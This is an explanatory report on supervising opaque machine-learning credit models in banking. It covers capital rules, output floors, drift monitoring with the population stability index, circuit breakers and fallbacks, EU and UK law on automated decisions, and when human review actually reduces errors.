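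With an LGD of 45%, €100 million of loans requires €4.6 million of capital if the PD is 2% and €3.7 million if it is 1%. A bank that underestimates defaults by half can therefore hold nearly €1 million less capital.

A bank can also lower its capital requirement without predicting fewer defaults. Suppose a boosted model divides the same loans into two equal groups, one with a PD of 1% and the other with 3%. The requirement falls to €4.3 million, because each increase in PD adds less to the requirement than the one before. The reduction is justified if the two groups really differ in risk, but if the model has only picked up quirks of its training data (overfitting), the bank holds too little capital.

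### Why estimates have to be plausible

A probability of default (PD) estimate has to reflect a long-run average across good and bad years, so a bank might wait a decade or more to find out whether its estimate was right. The rules therefore require estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". In the meantime, supervisors want a reason to believe an estimate beyond a good fit to past data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues trace this concern to 2001, when the Basel Committee warned that a "black box" that bank staff did not understand well gave no confidence in the ratings or the PD estimates.

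The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps write the EU's banking rules, has not banned machine learning from these models. The EBA's *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021) proposed that everyone involved should understand a model in proportion to their responsibility for it. Deloitte's *Adoption of advanced machine learning techniques for IRB models* lists other EBA recommendations, which were to avoid unnecessary complexity and to ensure especially reliable validation for models that change often or are hard to explain.

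The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) summarised 14 responses to that paper, a small sample from an industry with little experience of machine learning. Most of the banks that used machine learning, or planned to, wanted it to rank borrowers by risk. Few used it to estimate the default rate of each resulting grade, partly because that step needs a long history of data.

This division of labour removes much of the danger. In the example above, the bank could count the defaults in each group among loans not used in training, without having to read a tree. If both groups default at about 2%, the split was spurious and the requirement goes back to €4.6 million. But the count can't show whether the ranking will hold in a kind of recession missing from the data. Understanding the model would help answer that question.

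Human judgement is also an awkward substitute for an explanation here. EU rules already require banks to complement their models with it, and the EBA warns that model complexity makes this harder.

The ECB's revised guide to internal models, published in July 2025, aims to ensure that machine learning models are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. According to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Revised guide to internal models (EGIM)* (2025), validators should test how far results depend on randomness in training, and banks should record details such as random seeds so that they can reproduce a model. Banks should also check their explanation tools at least once a year and limit, monitor and justify overrides. The ECB thus expects these controls in addition to an adequate explanation. The June 2026 version keeps these expectations,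 according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

Banks still need the ECB's approval before they first use an internal model. But A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026) reports that, from 1 October, banks can make material changes to approved credit risk models shortly after submitting a complete application. A bank's own validation of a retrained model therefore matters more than before.

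### Restricted exposures and output floors

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise for models that perform well but fall short on explanation. Supervisors could allow them only for certain risk categories and exposures, or apply a stricter output floor.

Restricting exposures makes most sense where a bank has many defaults to learn from, as with credit cards. One bank or association told the EBA that machine learning was harder to use where defaults are rare, because it often needs larger datasets. A bank would also take longest to notice a mistake in these low-default portfolios.

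Basel III's output floor limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's capital requirement. Once the floor is fully phased in, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of the standardised figure. The standardised risk weight for ordinary consumer loans is 75%, so if the floor is applied to the €100 million of loans alone, their risk-weighted assets cannot fall below €54.4 million. Without a floor, the single 2% estimate gives €58.0 million and the boosted model's split gives €54.3 million. A 72.5% floor therefore leaves nearly all of the boosted model's reduction in place.

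A stricter floor soon removes the capital saving. At 80%, risk-weighted assets could not fall below €60 million, so if the stricter floor applied only to the boosted model, switching to that model would increase the bank's requirement. In this example, any floor above about 77% would have the same effect. The compromise may therefore offer banks less than it seems to, although they could still value a better ranking for its own sake.

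The floor is a compensating control because it works even if no one understands the model. It limits the damage from an estimate that is far too low, but it doesn't reveal that the estimate is wrong or help the bank avoid bad loans.

### The case for firmness

The best argument against strict limits on opaque models in capital calculations is that they can make risk measurement worse. Hurlin and Pérignon (2023), in *Machine Learning and IRB Capital Requirements*, note that supporters of machine learning expect it to measure credit risk better and widen access to credit, while growing concerns about opaque models are mainly about financial instability. Banks must also use their IRB ratings in lending decisions, so a bank that cannot use its best model for capital has to run a second model alongside it or lend on the basis of the weaker one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that a ban would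 discourage banks from developing good models. They note that at least one bank, Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk.

However, supervisors also need to compare banks. If two banks hold similar loans but one reports half the other's probability of default, a supervisor needs to know whether that bank chose better borrowers or built a model that makes its loans look safer. The ECB first developed its guide as part of a project to reduce such unwarranted differences. Opaque models make these differences harder to investigate. But supervisors can accept somewhat less explanation here, because they can compare banks' results on the same set of loans, and a floor limits the harm if an estimate is too low.

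The case for strictly requiring an explanation is stronger when the explanation is for customers. Someone refused credit over a missed payment that never happened can correct the mistake only if the lender gives that reason. The requirement is also less restrictive here, since a lender can keep an opaque model as long as it can produce accurate reasons.

Giving customers reasons is the one purpose of an explanation that no compensating control can serve. Testing can find many of a model's errors without an explanation, and a named reviewer can be accountable for its decisions. Controls are a poor way to foresee failure, but a floor or a limit on exposures can reduce the losses when a model fails. A reviewer can give real reasons only by making the decision on grounds other than the model's score, such as payslips that don't match the stated income. If the reviewer refuses an application because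 the score is 18%, the applicant is still owed the reasons for that score.

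## Monitoring, limits on use and automatic stops

A lender that cannot follow how its model reaches a score can still check the data going in, the scores coming out and, eventually, whether borrowers repay. These checks can reveal drift, a change after deployment that can make a model less accurate. The mix of applicants may change, for instance because an advertising campaign attracts younger people, or the same kind of applicant may become less likely to repay, perhaps because interest rates have risen. A lender can spot the first change within days but usually learns of the second only after borrowers default.

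### Checking the inputs

Input monitoring compares the current distribution of each input with its distribution when the lender built the model. A sudden change usually means a technical fault. For example, if a credit bureau's field for missed payments arrives empty and the lender's software reads that as zero, every applicant appears to have no missed payments. The lender should notice this within hours.

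Slower changes are harder to interpret. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for marketing. Every potential customer now has an extra enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody has become less likely to repay. A stability measure can't distinguish this from a real change in the applicants, so someone has to investigate.

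Checking inputs one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. The shares of applicants with low incomes and with high debts can stay the same while more applicants have both. Boosted trees get much of their accuracy from such combinations, so the lender needs to monitor the scores as well.

### The population stability index

The usual measure for scores is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides scores into $B$ bands and compares the share of applicants now in each band, $a_i$, with the share it expected, $e_i$:

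$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose the lender set up five bands that each held 20% of applicants when it built the model.

| Average predicted risk in band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 3% | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 6% | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
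| **Total** | | | **0.135** |

By convention, lenders take no action when the PSI is below 0.1, investigate when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may need to rebuild the model when it is higher. This lender should therefore investigate. If it refuses everyone in the riskiest band, its approval rate has already fallen from 80% to 70%.

The index doesn't show whether applicants have become riskier or safer. In the table, average predicted risk has risen from 8% to about 10%. If the actual shares were reversed, from 30% in the safest band to 10% in the riskiest, average risk would have fallen to under 6% and the PSI would still be 0.135.

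The thresholds have a weak basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to an example in a 1994 work by Lewis, who also named the index. Lewis did not derive them from any particular size of change or allow for the number of applicants. With only 40 applicants, chance alone would produce a reading of at least 0.135 about a quarter of the time, but with 10,000 it would almost never do so.

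Potgieter and colleagues simulated how the population stability index (PSI) behaves at different sample sizes. With 50 cases, ten bands and no real change, the PSI still reached the "rebuild" level about 24% of the time. With 500 cases and a moderate real shift, it almost never did, but few people would want to rebuild a model over that shift, because its true PSI was 0.1, the bottom of the "investigate" range. The customary thresholds are a problem for large lenders, because a PSI of 0.05 in a portfolio of a million borrowers is certainly a real change, yet it falls in the range that lenders customarily ignore.

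Potgieter and colleagues propose that a lender first decide how much change in any one band it can tolerate, then set the alarm level according to the number of cases and bands. This lets the lender relate the alarm to money. In the table, for example, if no band's share moves by more than 5 percentage points, average predicted risk cannot move by more than 2 points, and the lender can decide whether it could accept that.

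### Defaults, challengers and repeat tests

Outcomes analysis is the most direct test of the model's default predictions, but it is slow. Lenders usually define default as three missed payments within a 12-month cycle, according to du Pisanie and colleagues, so they must wait a year for a full comparison. They also need many loans. In a group of 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5%, five should default. Eight defaults would prove little, because eight or more would occur about 13% of the time even if the model were accurate. Among 10,000 customers with the same average predicted risk, 800 defaults instead of 500 would clearly show that the predictions were too low.

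A challenger model can give an earlier warning. The lender runs a simple scorecard in the background on every application and tracks how often the two models disagree. If disagreements rise from 6% of applicants to 12%, either the applicants have changed or one of the models has developed a fault, and analysts can start by reviewing the disputed cases. This works less well when both models use the same data, because they can make the same errors and still agree.

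A lender can test a model's stability without new applicants. It can change inputs slightly and look for jumps in the score, and it can also keep a few thousand old applications and rescore them regularly. If nobody has changed a boosted-tree model, any difference in the scores points to a fault in the software. Retraining will move some scores, so the lender should check how many decisions change. If retraining improves accuracy slightly but reverses 150 decisions out of 5,000, someone should read those 150 files before the new version goes live.

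Some models update themselves as new data arrive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change to such a model. In the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, the Canadian supervisor OSFI said firms should set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. A firm without such criteria could let a model drift a long way through many small updates that each seemed too minor to review.

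### What monitoring misses

A year is often too short a wait for loan defaults to appear. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) reports on a sample of US car loans of which 0.3% defaulted within 12 months and 2.7% within 36. A lender that waited a year would have seen only about one in nine of the defaults that occurred within three years.

If a model overestimates a group's risk and the lender refuses those applicants, the mistake doesn't show up in the default figures, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. The same problem limits comparisons between the boosted model in use and a challenger scorecard. When the two give different decisions, the lender can check the result only for applicants the boosted model approved, because the others never received loans.

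A lender can fill part of the gap by approving a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. If it lends £10,000 each to 200 applicants with a predicted default risk of 20%, it should expect 40 defaults. At a loss of £6,000 per default, these would cost £240,000 before interest. Lending £1,000 each instead would cut the cost to about £24,000, although people may repay small loans more reliably than large ones.

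Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 200 of a lender's 10,000 applicants have recently moved to the country, and a fault in the model cuts their approval rate from 80% to 40%. The overall approval rate falls only from 80% to 79.2%. If the applicants affected all move into the riskiest band, the PSI is about 0.0004, far below any alarm level. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar problem with average predicted risk, which can stay the same when one input moves applicants towards lower risk and another towards higher risk.

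Tracking approval rates by group would reveal the fault quickly if the lender had thought to track that group. The lender can't solve this by tracking every possible group. With 100 groups and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, it should expect one false alarm per check on average, and staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

### Automated lending in the pandemic

The pandemic was a severe test of lending models, because many people's ability to repay suddenly depended on things that the models' training data did not cover. Khoei compared automated and human underwriting of US car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Lenders tend to automate the easier decisions, so a direct comparison would be unfair. Khoei therefore used credit scores at which the probability of automated underwriting jumped by 16 to 24 percentage points at the finance arms of Nissan (720) and Volkswagen (660 and 700). Borrowers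 just above and just below these cut-offs were otherwise similar, so a difference in their defaults could reflect the underwriting method. Khoei then compared that difference before and after the pandemic began.

The sample contained 179,968 loans near the cut-offs. Khoei found no significant difference in defaults before the pandemic between automated and human-underwritten loans. Afterwards, default rates on automated loans rose relative to those on human-underwritten loans by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months of the loan, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months. The 12-month result is significant only at the 10% level.

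These increases look implausibly large next to a 36-month default rate of 2.7% for the whole sample. Crossing a cut-off changed the underwriting method for only a small share of borrowers, so Khoei's statistical technique scales up the difference in defaults. The unscaled difference works out at less than 1 percentage point. Khoei's results imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 26 points for the 36-month figure. The evidence that automated underwriting did relatively worse is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much worse.

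Khoei's second comparison uses 4.45 million loans to compare fully automated lenders with those that used both methods. Defaults at the fully automated lenders rose by 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 percentage points at 12, 24 and 36 months, relative to the mixed lenders. The 12-month increase was concentrated among borrowers with low credit scores, low incomes or large loans relative to the car's value. These figures are more plausible, but the two kinds of lender had different default rates from the start. On loans made before the pandemic, 8.3% of borrowers at mixed lenders defaulted within 36 months, compared with 2.2% at fully automated ones, so mixed lenders had more room to improve if defaults fell generally.

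Defaults apparently fell. Near the cut-offs, loans made before the pandemic defaulted more often than the sample as a whole, so later loans must have defaulted less often, probably with help from government support. Automated underwriting got worse only relative to human underwriting. A lender that compared predicted defaults with actual ones might have seen fewer than it expected and concluded that its model was fine. Khoei could detect the problem only because human underwriters had assessed some similar borrowers.

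Khoei argues that human underwriters realised that government support had inflated credit scores, expected layoffs in the industries hit hardest, and lent more cautiously. The loan terms fit this account, since automated loans became larger relative to the value of the car, but the data do not record what the underwriters were thinking. The underwriters also assessed each application themselves and could not see all the factors behind the automated recommendation, so their job differed from that of a reviewer who checks a model's score. The study is therefore better evidence for keeping staff who can underwrite loans on their own than for having staff approve or reject a model's output.

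The gap later narrowed, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models. They could not update them until they had repayment data from the new conditions. A lender waiting for such data needs controls that limit its losses before anyone knows the model is wrong.

### Caps and overlays

A cap on loan size reduces the loss from each mistake. If a model predicts a default rate of 5% and the true rate is 10%, a lender with 1,000 loans of £10,000 has 50 more defaults than it expected. If it loses 60% of each defaulted loan, those extra defaults cost £300,000. With a cap of £3,000 per loan, they would cost £90,000. A lender can also limit the total it lends through the model until it has the first year's repayment data. Or it can use the model only for applicants who resemble those in the training data and score everyone else with the old scorecard.

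These limits fit the description of compensating controls better than routine monitoring does, because they work even if nobody understands the model and they go beyond what a lender would do for an ordinary scorecard. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), a firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if it either has "compensating mitigants" in place or justifies using the model as it is. Limits on use also have a drawback for customers, since someone who needs £10,000 will have to borrow it elsewhere.

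An overlay adjusts the model's outputs for a whole group of cases. For example, a lender that expects layoffs in hospitality might multiply the predicted risk of everyone who works in it by 1.3. An applicant's score of 12% then rises to 15.6%, and a lender with a 15% cut-off refuses them. The Federal Reserve and other agencies list overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected. An overlay is much quicker than retraining because it doesn't require new repayment data, but without that data its accuracy depends on the judgement of the people who set it.

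A lender with an overlay should monitor both the raw and the adjusted scores, because the adjusted scores alone can hide a decline in the model's performance. It should also give the overlay an end date, so that someone has to justify it again. In the US, an overlay also affects the reasons that the lender must give applicants for a refusal. The hospitality worker would have got the loan without the overlay, so their industry is one of the reasons for the refusal. A notice based only on the model's SHAP values would omit it.

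### Circuit breakers and fallbacks

Automatic circuit breakers are most useful against sudden faults. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and normally approves 80%. Chance alone would take the daily approval rate below 76% or above 84% only about once in 640 days, so a breaker set at those limits would rarely stop the model when nothing was wrong. Approval rates also vary with the day of the week and with marketing, so the limits would have to be somewhat wider. If the field for missed payments went blank, approvals might reach 90% by lunchtime, and the breaker would stop the model that day. If the population stability index (PSI) rises gradually to 0.135 over several months, an investigation is more appropriate than an automatic stop.

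OSFI expects firms to define what counts as a breach, plan for a model's deterioration or failure, and have procedures for escalating problems. It doesn't specify who should set the limits that trigger a stop. The sales team is a poor choice, because it loses business whenever the model is stopped. In a sensible arrangement, the risk department would set the limits before launch, any manager on duty could stop the model, and only the risk department could restart it or widen the limits.

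OSFI's guideline also leaves firms to decide what happens to cases in progress. Applications that the model has not scored can go straight to a fallback. The lender should hold any decision it hasn't yet sent and score the application again. A US lender cannot hold applications for long, because of the 30-day deadline for adverse action notices. Decisions already sent are harder to fix. If the fault made applicants look too safe, the lender may have to honour loans it has agreed. If it made them look too risky, the lender has to find the people it wrongly refused, which is possible only if it recorded the data and model version behind each decision.

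The obvious fallback is the scorecard that the opaque model replaced. OSFI advises firms to keep a retired model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. Switching to the scorecard works if the fault is in the opaque model itself. But if the credit bureau is sending bad data, the scorecard will probably use the same data, and in a pandemic both models' training data may be out of date. The Federal Reserve and other agencies count such shared dependence as part of a bank's aggregate model risk.

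Human reviewers are a more independent fallback, but a lender rarely has enough of them. If a lender receives 1,000 applications a day, the model normally refers 100 of them to reviewers, and each reviewer can handle 40, the lender needs three reviewers. It needs 25 when the model is switched off. Khoei estimates that lenders reduced the share of loans they automated by only 2.6 percentage points after the pandemic began, because their underwriters were already busy and new ones took time to hire and train.

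The remaining option is to lend less or stop lending. Khoei cites Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, who report that some online lenders to small US businesses cut or halted lending in March 2020 as their models became unreliable. This protects the lender, but businesses lose access to credit when they may need it most.

How the lender restarts the model should depend on why it stopped. After a data fault, the lender can correct the data, rescore the affected applications and check that approvals are back to normal. It might then restart the model on a tenth of applications while the fallback handles the rest. After an economic shock, normal-looking scores are much less reassuring, because the same scores may now correspond to a different risk of default. The lender may have to treat the model as new and keep a low cap on loan size until it has seen how borrowers repay loans made since the shock.

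## Human review: its forms, legal tests and error arithmetic

Monitoring can show a lender that its decisions as a whole have gone wrong, but to correct a decision about one applicant, someone has to look at that applicant's case. Staff can review every decision before it takes effect, only flagged cases, a sample of decisions afterwards, or decisions that customers appeal.

### What each form of review can catch

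Reviewing every decision in advance is the only form of review that gives the lender a chance to correct any mistake before it does harm, but it is also the most expensive. A lender with 1,000 applications a day needs 25 reviewers if each handles 40 files. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, each reviewer sees about one error a day. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) that people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails in an obvious way.

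Reviewing only flagged cases costs much less, but reviewers won't see errors in cases that aren't flagged. A lender with a 15% cut-off might refer every applicant whose predicted risk is between 12% and 18%. If a data fault gives a risky applicant a score of 4%, nobody reviews the application. The EDPS cautions against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a person, because the system may not detect that it can't handle a case. A flag that doesn't depend on the score, such as a mismatch between payslips and stated income, would catch some of these errors.

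Checking a sample of decisions after they are made gives a good estimate of how often the model is wrong. If 9 of 300 sampled decisions are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 1.5% and 5.5%. Sampling is poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects 20 of 10,000 applicants, a random sample of 300 has only a 46% chance of including any of them. Sampling also corrects errors only for applicants in the sample, and those corrections come late.

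An appeal can bring in information that neither the model nor the lender had. But nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received, and many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. A lender therefore can't use successful appeals to estimate the model's error rate.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Under data protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and it is sometimes a duty in its own right, according to *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils.

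Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that a firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

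A firm can avoid these restrictions by involving a person, but 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require that involvement to be meaningful. If an employee approves every score without examining the case, the decision is still solely automated.

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that people will meet payment commitments and supplies the scores to other firms. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, the National Law Review reports. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that the agency made no decisions because any harm came from the independent decision of the firm using the score. The Court left a German court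 to determine whether national law contained a valid exception.

The ruling concerned an outside agency, but its reasoning seems relevant to a bank's own model. If a low score almost always leads to a refusal, a loan officer's signature on each refusal adds little. But a bank should rely heavily on a good model, and the Court did not say how much reliance is too much.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

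The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. According to Rijo, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Firms may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, although stricter rules apply to health information and other special categories of data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

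Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what the person involved should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
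- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to each decision about a person, and the review must come before the firm applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody reviews the remaining cases. If a UK lender reviews only flagged cases, only those cases fall outside the rules on automated decisions. For the rest, it must provide the safeguards listed in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026): information about the decision and ways to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

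For an opaque model, the training requirement is more workable if it means that reviewers should know the model's main inputs, what information it lacks and where it has failed before. A literal reading would disqualify every reviewer of a boosted model with 6,200 splits, because nobody fully understands such a model's logic. The ICO partly acknowledges this problem, warning that complex profiling can make it hard for reviewers to explain or challenge an outcome.

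The ICO published this guidance for consultation in March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's impact assessment of the draft (2026) cites evidence that firms implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which suggests they need clearer rules.

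### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly governs how developers build high-risk systems. They must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that these people be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

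Being aware of a bias is a low standard, since a reviewer can know that people tend to follow a score and still follow it. The article's software requirements are more useful because they would bar a supplier from delivering a lender a system that gives reviewers no way to reverse a refusal.

Like the other postponed rules, these don't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Under the amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex), a private firm's system on the market or in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore run an existing credit model outside Article 14 for years, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. Lenders and regulators may well disagree about whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

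### A reviewer who sees only the score

Suppose a reviewer's screen shows only "18%, refuse" and two buttons, one to confirm the decision and one to reverse it. The reviewer has full authority to press either, but no grounds for disagreeing with the decision. This arrangement fails the UK test because the reviewer can't take into account the data behind the decision, and EU authorities would probably call it a token review.

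Adding SHAP values would be of limited help, because they would show the reviewer that missed payments raised the score but not whether the applicant had missed any. To check that, the reviewer needs the file and enough time to read it.

Regulators often look for careless reviewers by checking how often they agree with the model. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO wanted firms to flag reviewers who routinely agreed and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed the output. The second condition is essential because careful reviewers also routinely agree with an accurate model. If a model is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 97% of cases, and one who approves everything will agree in 100%. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations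 in 95% of cases. That rate could result from officers carefully checking a good system or from officers who had stopped checking.

### An analyst who clears mostly false alerts

Banks also use models to flag payments that might be money laundering. An analyst then closes each alert or reports the customer to the authorities. If 30 of every 1,000 alerts deserved a report, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 97% of the time.

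As written, this procedure is a good example of human involvement, because the analyst sees the customer's payment history, has authority to decide and acts before any report goes out. But by the hundredth false alert of the week, the analyst may have stopped reading closely, and the written procedure won't show this. The EDPS recommends that auditors check for alert fatigue, and argues that when someone misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system allowed an unmanageable number of alerts.

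It also describes an airport security technique that could help. Screening software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and shows staff whether they spotted them. A bank could similarly mix disguised versions of known laundering cases into the queue, which would also show how often analysts catch real ones.

Data protection law helps customers most when a bank acts against them before anyone has reviewed the case. The ICO says automatically freezing an account over possible fraud can be a significant decision, so an analyst who opens the case three days later is too late to count as meaningful involvement. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar view when it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful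 automated decision-making*). The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has appealed.

These rules offer little protection against the opposite mistake, in which the analyst closes a valid alert. The customer then has nothing to complain about, and the harm falls on victims of crime and on the bank. The AI Act doesn't list banks' money-laundering checks as a high-risk use, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them. Analysts also can't catch laundering that the model never flagged.

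### The break-even condition

A human review that passes every legal test can still make decisions worse. Suppose a lender makes $N$ decisions and its model gets a share $e$ of them wrong. A decision is wrong if applying the lender's policy to a complete and accurate file would have led to the opposite decision. Whether an applicant repays is a poor test of a single decision, because most applicants with an 18% risk of default would have repaid.

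Reviewers correct a share $c$ of the model's errors, called the catch rate. They also reverse a share $w$ of its correct decisions, called the wrongful reversal rate. The number of errors after review is

$$N\bigl[e(1-c) + (1-e)w\bigr]$$

Without review it would be $Ne$. Review therefore reduces errors only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,w$$

For example, if a model makes 10,000 decisions and is wrong 3% of the time, it makes 300 errors. Reviewers who catch half of these errors leave 150 uncorrected. If they also reverse 5% of the 9,700 correct decisions, they add 485 new errors, so the lender ends up with 635 errors instead of 300. The table compares this with other arrangements.

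| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Reviewers catch half the errors and reverse 5% of correct decisions | 150 | 485 | 635 |
| Reviewers catch every error but still reverse 5% of correct decisions | 300 | 485 | 485 |
| Reviewers see only the score and reverse 5% of all decisions at random | 15 | 485 | 770 |
| Reviewers see only 1,000 flagged cases, which contain 200 of the errors | 100 | 40 | 240 |
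| Two independent reviewers must both agree to a reversal | 75 | 24 | 249 |

In the worked example, even reviewers who caught every error would add more errors than they removed if they reversed 5% of correct decisions. If they caught only half the errors, they would have to reverse fewer than about 1.5% of correct decisions to reduce the total. Review reduces errors only if more than half of all reversals are right, and in the example only 24% are. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may not help, because they will probably reverse more correct decisions as well as catch more errors.

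The more accurate the model, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on its decisions. At a 3% error rate, they must be more than 32 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. At 20%, the rate among the flagged cases in the table, the threshold falls to four times. The gain from flagging disappears if the flag picks out errors no better than chance.

The last row uses the four-eyes principle, which the EDPS recommends for critical decisions. The result depends on the two reviewers judging independently. A reviewer who knows that a colleague wants to reverse a decision may be inclined to agree, and two reviewers who rely on the same misleading document will make the same mistake.

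### When errors have different costs

Counting errors treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad. If $L_m$ is the average cost of an error that reviewers correct, $L_r$ the average cost of one they create and $k$ the cost of reviewing a case, review is worthwhile if

$$e\,c\,L_m > (1-e)\,w\,L_r + k$$

Suppose a wrong approval costs the lender £3,000 on average, a wrong refusal costs it £600 in lost profit, and a review costs £5. If the 10,000 decisions are all approvals, reviewers with the rates in the worked example save £450,000 by stopping 150 bad loans and lose £291,000 by refusing 485 good applicants. After £50,000 in staff costs, the lender is £109,000 better off, even though it makes more than twice as many errors as it would without review.

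If the 10,000 decisions are all refusals, the same reviewers leave the lender about £1.4 million worse off, because they approve 150 good applicants and 485 bad ones. A lender considering only its own costs would therefore prefer to review approvals, while data protection law mainly concerns refusals. Including applicants' losses would justify reviewing refusals only if each wrong refusal cost the applicant about £9,400 or more. Reducing the reviewers' wrongful reversals would be a much cheaper solution.

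Money-laundering alerts are a very different case, because 97% of them are false. If analysts reviewing 1,000 alerts correctly close 90% of the 970 false ones and wrongly close 20% of the 30 true ones, they prevent 873 unjustified reports and miss 6 justified ones. Review is worse than reporting every alert only if a missed report does more than about 145 times as much harm as an unjustified one.

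### Green's objection and the EDPS paper

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. Green also argued that, by assuming people can do it, the policies legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms that governments might not have been able to justify without the policies. Green proposes that agencies first show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, then submit both justifications to public review.

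Unlike in government, a refused loan applicant can try another bank, and repayment data reveal some of a model's errors. These differences help, but Green's argument still applies when a supervisor accepts an opaque model because a person will check its output. If nobody has measured what that person catches, the review makes the model easier to approve without making it safer.

The EDPS paper cites Green and reaches a similar conclusion. It challenges twelve common assumptions about human oversight, including that people and machines together work better than either alone, that reviewers have the authority to disagree, and that explanations help them do so. It quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that firms install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

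Some of its examples closely resemble the work of a bank's review team. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them, because their targets rewarded volume.

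These cases show that review can fail, but not how often. The EDPS chose them to illustrate failures and drew them from fields as varied as aviation and medicine. Its account of IBM's cancer treatment adviser relies on a blog post. The Polish and Australian failures also had causes that managers could have removed, such as targets and workloads. Bainbridge's objection is harder to answer, because however well a lender trains its staff, it is still asking them to check a model that is usually better than they are.

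### Replies to the objection

One reply is that oversight fails when organisations don't provide the conditions for it. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose work the EDPS paper draws on, name four: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. A bank can work on these conditions, but an opaque model restricts access to the relevant information, and a bank could meet all four without reducing errors.

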